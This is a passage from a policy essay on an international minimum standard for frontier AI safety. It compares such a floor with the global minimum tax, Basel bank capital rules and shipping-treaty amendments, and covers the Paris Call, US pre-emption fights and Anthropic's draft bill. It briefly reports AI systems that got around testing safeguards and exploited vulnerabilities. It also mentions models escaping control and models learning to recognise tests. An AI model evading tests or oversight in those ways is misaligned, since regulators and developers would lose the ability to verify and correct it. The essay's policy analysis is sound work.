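In the earlier example, a lightly taxed subsidiary owed a top-up of €8 million. If its parent is American and the host state has a domestic top-up tax, the subsidiary still owes the full amount despite the exemption. If the host has no such tax, no third state can collect the €8 million any more, though the United States' own tax on foreign profits may take part of it. The host can once again offer American companies a real discount by not collecting the top-up itself.

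Under the package, a top-up tax that spared only American groups would lose its international recognition, so a host has to tax every large group or none. In *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*, Sarson, who heads tax policy at the accountancy firm KPMG, warns that some havens might choose to tax none if most of their investment is American. Even so, Sarson thinks the tax, which the German chancellor declared dead at one point during the negotiations, came out of them better than many expected.

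Other states may ask for the same exemption, but in January 2026 only the United States qualified. An applicant needs a headline corporate tax rate of at least 20 per cent, a minimum tax of at least 15 per cent on domestic profits and a broad tax on its companies' foreign profits. It must also show that there is no material risk of its large groups paying less than 15 per cent overall, at home or abroad. Sarson thinks countries without an American-style minimum tax would find it hard to meet these conditions. China had pushed for looser treatment of tax incentives instead, and got less than it wanted.

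The conditions fit existing American law closely, so the United States gave up little to meet them. The exemption still left most of the structure in place. Domestic top-up taxes apply to everyone, and the two outer layers still cover groups from other countries. It helped that dozens of governments had already enacted the tax when the United States demanded an exemption. An AI floor would not have that advantage if negotiators offered an exemption at the beginning.

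An exemption would also do more harm in AI than in tax. Excusing American developers would leave most frontier AI development outside the standard and give developers elsewhere a reason to move to the United States. Mayer Brown raises the same possibility for tax, where foreign groups might relocate their parent companies to gain the exemption.

The tax agreement's list of conditions is worth copying. States could accept American rules in place of the minimum standard if those rules required tests for the three risks in the draft, set a deadline for incident reports and gave a regulator power to hold back a dangerous model. The present American testing scheme would not qualify because it is voluntary. Either way, participating states could keep their own conditions on the sale of models, just as host states kept their top-up taxes.

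### Starting with every state

On 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He was speaking at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that states needed common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such baselines would be international minimum standards if states had to write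 them into law.

The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which gives all countries the same evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice. Neither can impose rules, but they give countries without frontier developers a part in writing the standard. The labour and intellectual property disputes showed that this is worth having. Participants in Barbados also asked for regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic amount of computing power. A minimum standard that came out of this process would probably include some such reward for joining.

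The process is slow, however. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014 and still have no binding treaty. The British think tank Chatham House also warns that the UN's search for consensus can reduce an agreement to the weakest terms that every government will accept. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to work to meet the one-year deadline.

UN bodies can produce demanding technical standards. The UN's shipping and aviation agencies have done so, and their rules work largely because individual ports and airports act on them. The same division of labour might suit AI, with all states settling the standard at the UN and those with large markets enforcing it.

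### Positions at the end of 2026

The American government prefers voluntary measures. In November President Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). On 29 September Trump had signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The text adds that "it may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time, which leaves some room for a later American government to do so.

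Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argue for a UN-centred framework, note that China also wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Such a body could set common principles and help poorer countries build their own AI, but it might not be able to check compliance. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. China's support for international cooperation therefore doesn't mean that it supports enforceable minimum standards.

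The European Union has the most demanding AI law, but Chatham House describes the EU as retreating from safety towards competitiveness because of industry pressure and fear of an American backlash. The think tank adds that many smaller countries care more about getting access to AI than about regulating it strictly.

But in September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for more than Chatham House's account would suggest. They called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) opens with a warning about AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain, which will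 hold the G20 presidency in 2027, wants to take international AI standards to the group that year.

Developers are divided too. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Support for a slowdown does not show which legal limits a company would accept. Anthropic, for instance, has been circulating its own draft of a federal AI bill.

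| Government or company | Stated preference | Strongest step so far |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Self-policing and voluntary tests | Voluntary accord with developers |
| China | Cooperation through the UN and a new world AI organisation | National guidance, and a dialogue with the United States |
| European Union | Binding rules, with more concern for competitiveness | AI Act |
| Leaders behind the September call | Mandatory tests and perhaps an oversight body | A joint statement |
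| Countries at the Barbados summit | Human control of frontier models, and access to computing power | A call for investment |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside testing, and some support for a slowdown | Paris Call and the American accord |
| Google and Meta | Google's AI chief wants an American standards body, Meta's head wants speed | The American accord only |

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, is the closest governments and developers have come to a common text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and the declaration remained open to others. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration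 on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signatories, but not the Japanese company Sakana AI, which was on the first list.

The declaration singles out much the same risks as the draft floor: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers promise to be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also want to share information about serious incidents, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration does not cover protecting model weights from theft. The list of urgent priorities differs slightly between versions, since the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification and the Canadian version does not.

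The declaration's wording leaves each signatory considerable freedom. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and there is no deadline for incident reports. Developers agree to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a government with weak standards could honour the declaration without changing them. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak and that there are no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

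As a minimum standard, the Paris Call has some content but no monitoring or enforcement. Its practical value depends mostly on the promised common framework for evaluations. If the signatories agreed on how to run the same few tests, each government could require those tests by law.

### Whether Washington and Beijing could agree

Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for the United States and China at present. It argues that the United States has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China will not open its models to outside inspectors. Each country also hopes that more powerful AI will give it a lasting strategic advantage. Chatham House expects serious governance only after a crisis makes the dangers of doing nothing clear.

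Others think a narrow agreement is possible. The commentary that GCSP republished in July cites Bessent's announcement in May that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. It argues that states usually start with practical measures against a few shared dangers and build institutions later. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames American export controls for blocking cooperation and argues that guardrails cannot be globally acceptable without China.

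The two governments have since made some progress. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also scheduled a dialogue on AI risks and benefits for November (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*), which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). American chip controls were still in place at the time, so the controls do not rule out all cooperation, although they may well limit it.

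An incident channel does not contradict Chatham House, because neither side has to let the other inspect anything. The real disagreement is about how much the two powers could do without inspections. Duties in the draft floor differ in this respect:

- **Protecting weights.** Each government already wants to stop criminals and foreign spies from stealing its companies' models. It would gain from doing so even if the other did not.

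- **Reporting incidents.** A government can warn its rival about a dangerous failure without revealing how the model works. Its rival may also find out about a concealed incident once the damage spreads.

- **Holding back a dangerous model.** A government that delays its own developer may lose ground if its rival secretly does not. This duty needs much more trust, or much better verification.

A first agreement could cover model weights and incidents and leave decisions about release to each government. Open models would complicate even this limited agreement. Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their most capable models, and a promise to keep advanced AI from terrorists would mean little if anyone could download it. China and the United States would both have to require testing before open models are published. Each could do this through national law without admitting foreign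 inspectors.

Such a deal could ease the assurance problem, though it would not end the race for a strategic lead. If each side reported incidents honestly for a few years, the other would find its assurances about testing somewhat easier to believe.

### A floor without the United States or China

Suppose the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and some other states adopted the draft floor by themselves. They would bind their own developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. No member could then attract another member's developers by relaxing its rules below the floor. Each would still fear losing developers to the United States, so the agreement would reduce the pressure to deregulate without removing it.

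The club's influence on American and Chinese developers would depend on the size of its market. The developer in the earlier example, with sales of $10 billion a year, would probably accept a month of testing even if participating states accounted for 30 per cent of those sales instead of 60. Testing would delay about $0.25 billion of sales, whereas refusing would forfeit $3 billion a year. If the club instead required the developer to hold back each new model everywhere for six months, this could cost $5 billion a year, assuming all its sales depended on the new model. Leaving the club's market would then be cheaper at a 30 per cent share, but at 60 per cent it would cost $6 billion a year, so the developer would have reason to stay.

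A club of middle powers could secure tests, incident reports and outside assessments more easily than it could secure a long worldwide delay, partly because developers have less reason to refuse duties they already perform under the EU's code or California's law.

The American government might object even if its companies did not. In the tax dispute, Congress aimed its retaliation at the residual rule, and the final deal left domestic top-up taxes alone. This suggests Washington would be more likely to tolerate tests for models sold in Europe than a European penalty for releasing an untested model in the United States. The club could begin with conditions on sale and hold the wider penalty in reserve. People in its territory would then remain exposed to attacks that use models released elsewhere.

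The club could do almost nothing about some dangers. It could make sales conditional on how a company handles its internal models, but a company with a large enough home market could refuse. It could not recall weights that a Chinese developer had published. It would also struggle to use its position in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines and Japan supplies other essential equipment, but according to the Cairo Review essay, American controls drew both countries unwillingly into the contest with China. They would be even less willing to withhold equipment from chipmakers that supply American companies.

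The club would also have to find enough testers. Chatham House reports that the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, while one industry estimate puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion. Regulators do not need to match spending on data centres, but companies with budgets this large could probably outbid them easily for experts. The club would need fewer experts if its members shared one testing institute, as in the backstop order.

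The minimum standards should allow both powers to join. The United States could qualify through equivalent national law, as it did for the minimum tax. China could qualify without giving foreigners its model weights, provided that other states could examine how its regulator reached decisions. A trial of the tests would also be useful if Chatham House is right that the largest powers will act only after a crisis. The Bank of England had been weighting banks' assets by risk since 1980, so it and the Federal Reserve had a working method to start from when they began to negotiate.

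## Keeping the floor from becoming a ceiling

A minimum standard can hold safety back in three ways. Negotiators may set it no higher than the least willing state will accept. States that already have stricter rules may relax them to the minimum. Or the text may stay the same while the technology changes, until complying with it no longer makes anyone much safer.

### A minimum that starts too low

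Suppose five states negotiate how long a developer must test a model before release, and the longest periods they would accept are 5, 10, 20, 20 and 30 working days. If all five have to agree, the minimum will be 5 days, although four of them would have accepted more. A 20-day minimum would leave two states outside, but it would still be the better choice if the other three had a large enough share of the market to make staying out expensive.

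A 5-day minimum has some value, because it stops a government from offering developers no tests at all. But governments may then treat the matter as settled. Optional annexes, like those in MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, could help prevent this. Every MARPOL member must accept the annexes on oil and liquid chemicals, but can choose whether to accept those on sewage, garbage and air pollution. An AI agreement could likewise require 5 days of testing from every member and offer a 20-day annex to states that wanted it. Those states would lose some protection against undercutting, since the others could still attract developers with shorter tests.

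### How American bank rules moved towards the minimum

In July 2023 American regulators proposed a stricter version of the last Basel III reforms than the Basel Committee had agreed. The proposed risk weights for home loans, for example, were 20 percentage points above the Basel figures. The proposal also covered large regional banks, although the Basel standards apply only to internationally active banks.

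The Federal Reserve estimated that the plan would raise capital requirements by 16 per cent for the affected bank holding companies, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Roland's *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks* (2026) reports an increase of 19 per cent for the largest banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* puts the increase at only 9 per cent, so the size of the later retreat depends partly on which estimate one uses.

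Banks fought the plan, and in March 2026 the regulators published a much milder one. Its main part covers only the two highest categories of bank, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026), though its rules on trading risk extend to any bank that trades enough. The table shows how the plans would affect a bank that now needs $100 billion of capital.

| Plan | Change in required capital | New requirement |
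|---|---|---|
| 2023 proposal | +16% to +19% | $116–119 billion |
| 2026 Basel proposal alone | +1.6% | $101.6 billion |
| 2026 Basel proposal with three other recent rules | −6% | $94 billion |
| 2026 proposals with planned stress-test changes, largest banks | −4.8% | $95.2 billion |

The second and third rows use the Congressional Research Service's figures and the last uses Roland's. An analysis on Mondaq gives 1.4 per cent for the Basel part. The regulators themselves expect capital in the banking system to "modestly decrease" but stay well above its level before the financial crisis, according to the OCC (2026), one of the three agencies involved. The rules were not yet final on 1 December 2026, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress she expected a vote by the end of the month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

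The move towards the minimum is clearer in another requirement, the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with all its assets, whatever their risk. The Basel standard requires the largest banks to hold 3 per cent plus half of an international surcharge based on their importance. The United States had required a flat 5 per cent from these banks' holding companies, but it switched to the Basel formula in November 2025. A holding company with a 2 per cent surcharge now needs 4 per cent instead of 5. The Federal Reserve (2025) estimated that the change would lower the holding companies' overall capital requirements by less than 2 per cent.

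The Basel standard is only partly to blame for this. Banks had been lobbying for lower requirements, and a new administration was more sympathetic to them. Without the standard, regulators might have cut further, and the Basel part of the 2026 package still raises requirements slightly. But the standard let opponents of the 2023 plan call everything above the Basel figures an excess that foreign banks did not have to bear, while still saying that they supported the international standard.

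The EU's response shows that the same argument can lead a state to fall below the minimum. After the Basel Committee's deadline had passed, the European Commission postponed the EU's new rules for banks' trading books (the securities and derivatives they hold to trade) from January 2025 to January 2026, and then to January 2027. It said that European banks needed a level playing field with American and British competitors. American delay had become a reason for European delay, which a minimum standard is supposed to prevent.

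### States that stayed above the minimum

Sweden and Switzerland required their largest banks to hold more capital than the Basel minimum. From 2015 Sweden required its four largest banks to hold top-quality capital worth 12 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, while the Basel minimum, including its general buffer, was 7 per cent. In 2010 a Swiss government commission recommended that UBS and Credit Suisse hold 19 per cent, including bonds that convert into shares in a crisis, against a Basel total of 10.5 per cent. Switzerland put the main recommendations into law. Credit Suisse still collapsed in 2023, while reporting more capital than the rules required. The Swiss government responded in 2025 by proposing rules that it estimated would require UBS to hold up to $26 billion more capital.

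Both countries have banks that are very large compared with their economies, so a bank failure would hurt their taxpayers badly. A state that hosts frontier AI developers has less reason to exceed the minimum, because much of the harm from a dangerous model may fall on other countries.

Staying above the minimum also carried the risk that banks would leave. Nordea, one of the four Swedish banks, moved its headquarters from Stockholm to Helsinki in 2018, saying it wanted the same rules as its European competitors. Sweden stayed above the minimum anyway, helped by part of the Basel standard. When lending grows too fast, a country can demand extra capital against loans made within its borders, and other members must apply that demand, up to 2.5 percentage points, to their own banks' loans there. Nordea therefore still has to meet this Swedish requirement on its Swedish loans.

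A floor can also make higher standards easier to set, as in the tax example where the large country raised its rate once the small one had a minimum. Suppose a developer will leave a strict state if testing there takes more than 30 days longer than in the most lenient alternative. If another state requires no tests, the strict state can require up to 30 days. If an agreement sets a minimum of 20 days everywhere, the strict state can require up to 50 without losing the developer. This works only if developers compare countries. A developer that objects to any test longer than 30 days will press for the minimum and can cite the international agreement in support.

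The global minimum tax gives some support to the hope that a floor won't become a ceiling, since few states with higher rates cut them towards 15 per cent. The banking record is less encouraging. A floor seems to protect stricter states better from foreign competition than from pressure from their own companies.

### Laws that override stricter local rules

In a federal country, a national law can turn a minimum into a ceiling by pre-empting, or overriding, state laws. Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. In the United States, no federal statute had overridden state AI safety laws by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three weaker measures: an executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed policy statement by the Federal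 Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency.

The executive order President Trump signed in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. Many states appear to agree. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that they kept passing AI laws after the order. But federal pressure can change state laws even without that power. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department, Colorado replaced its AI law with one based mainly on giving notice.

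Congress has been considering broader pre-emption. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft in June. According to MacKenzie, in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, a campaign group objected that it turned the floor set by state laws into a ceiling. LawAI, a legal research group, opposed the draft as written but thought that narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would make it an excellent first step. The bill that followed in July, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

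Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would override state laws in the same areas. It would let the federal government block a model only if a court found a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to make the case itself, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

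Critics objected to what would replace the state laws. Evaluators would need no licence, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering developers the least demanding audits. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on AI that automates AI research.

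Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied that the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He described the draft as a translation of policy ideas that did not include everything Anthropic wanted to become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that Cimino had addressed particular complaints but not the central problem.

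Anthropic reasonably worries that a government with the power to block models might use it against companies it dislikes, and asking a court to decide is one way to limit that power. But this worry does not justify a law that only Congress can update. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that early AI policies are at least a year behind the technology.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that Congress rarely overrides state laws without replacing them with a federal rule. It adds that Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one. Strict state laws can therefore help bring about a national minimum. If the national law then forbids stricter state laws, it removes the pressure that led to its passage.

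Trahan has since proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective, which is not always obvious. California, for example, requires incident reports within 24 hours in emergencies and within 15 days otherwise. The first deadline is stricter than a federal limit of 72 hours, and the second is looser. A rule-by-rule comparison like the Basel Committee's would keep California's emergency deadline and replace the other one.

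The last item of the draft floor lets any participating state require more, but "state" there means a country. The agreement would therefore allow the American government to enact the floor as federal law and forbid California to exceed it.

### Amending a treaty while the technology changes

Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, the shipping safety convention, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of member governments had formally accepted it. Although few governments opposed the amendments agreed between 1966 and 1973, too few got around to accepting them for any to reach that threshold.

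The 1974 version reversed the default for most technical rules by treating silence as consent, a procedure known as tacit acceptance. A committee open to all members adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority and sets a deadline for governments to object, at least a year later. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline for every member except those that objected.

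Amendments to International Maritime Organization (IMO) rules normally take effect at least 18 months after adoption. After the attacks of September 2001, governments adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, which took effect in July 2004. Most changes take longer because the IMO groups them into four-year cycles so that shipyards and crews can keep up. An amendment that just misses one deadline may wait more than five years.

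The shortest procedure for amending shipping rules takes about 18 months, which is fast compared with banking but slow compared with AI. The Basel Committee agreed its final banking reforms in 2017, and Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes the American effort to apply them as almost a decade long. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and two successors by mid-December. At one release every two months, nine models would appear during a single shipping amendment. At its recent rate of growth, the largest data centre would be about six times as powerful by the end of those 18 months.

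The IMO's second test, which lets states with half of the world's shipping tonnage block an amendment, would also cause trouble if copied for AI. If the threshold were half of the world's AI computing power, the United States could block a change alone. Counting states instead would remove that veto, but the United States could still object and exempt itself. No voting rule can bind a large host that is determined to stay out of an amendment. Tacit acceptance deals with delay and neglect, which were the problem in shipping.

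Some treaties and laws have faster procedures for updating their rules. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, can vote by special majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every member six months after notice. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the computation threshold for general-purpose models unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period either can extend by another three.

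### Clauses that would keep the minimum useful

The draft floor already includes an explicit right to exceed it, but it should also forbid governments to cite the agreement to override stricter regional rules. Other participants should accept that their developers must meet a stricter state's requirements for models sold there, as foreign regulators do with Sweden's extra capital requirements. This right should not depend on permission. California needs federal permission to set stricter car emission standards, and in 2025 Congress cancelled permissions the state already had. The drawback is fragmentation, since developers would face more rules, and some governments would present protectionist rules as safety measures. Some federal governments might also refuse to sign a text that restricted their power over their own states, so the protection for regional rules is the part negotiators would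 most likely have to give up.

The draft has states review the computation threshold every year, but the old figure stays if they can't agree on a new one. A better clause would extend the review to the tests and security rules, require a published proposal and set a date for the vote. But reviews take up the time of scarce experts, and each one gives companies another chance to ask for weaker rules.

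**Automatic tightening.** States could agree at the start to raise the number of tests a model must complete without failure from 3,000 to 6,000 after one year and 12,000 after two. A pass would then rule out failure rates above 1 in 4,000, rather than 1 in 1,000. The IMO used a similar schedule to raise energy-efficiency targets for new ships in steps from 2015. Developers can prepare for a known schedule, and a government that wants to stop it has to act openly. But negotiators have to guess what will matter in two years, and developers may end up paying for thousands of extra tests that their models have learned to recognise. Governments may also suspend the schedule just as it becomes burdensome, as the EU did with its trading-book rules.

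The treaty itself would contain the duties and states' right to exceed the minimum, while technical annexes would hold the tests, the threshold and the list of security measures. A committee of national testing institutes could change an annex by a two-thirds vote, and the change would take effect after 90 days unless a third of the participating states objected. Some model releases are less than 90 days apart, so new tests should apply to models already on sale as well as to later ones.

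Delegation moves decisions from elected legislators to officials, and the few countries with the most testers would have the most influence over those decisions. Constitutions may also limit delegation. In 2006 an American appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the ozone treaty's members as enforceable American law, partly because of doubts about giving legislative power to an international body. Congress would probably have to authorise an American agency to adopt each change to an AI annex, which would add months.

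A procedure for updating rules quickly can also be used to weaken them quickly. The European Commission used a delegated act to postpone the trading-book rules, and it can use the same kind of instrument to change the AI threshold. The 90-day procedure should therefore apply only to changes that tighten an annex or replace a test with an equally demanding one, while any loosening would need the approval of every participating state. However, one government could then keep a useless requirement in place for years by refusing to drop it.
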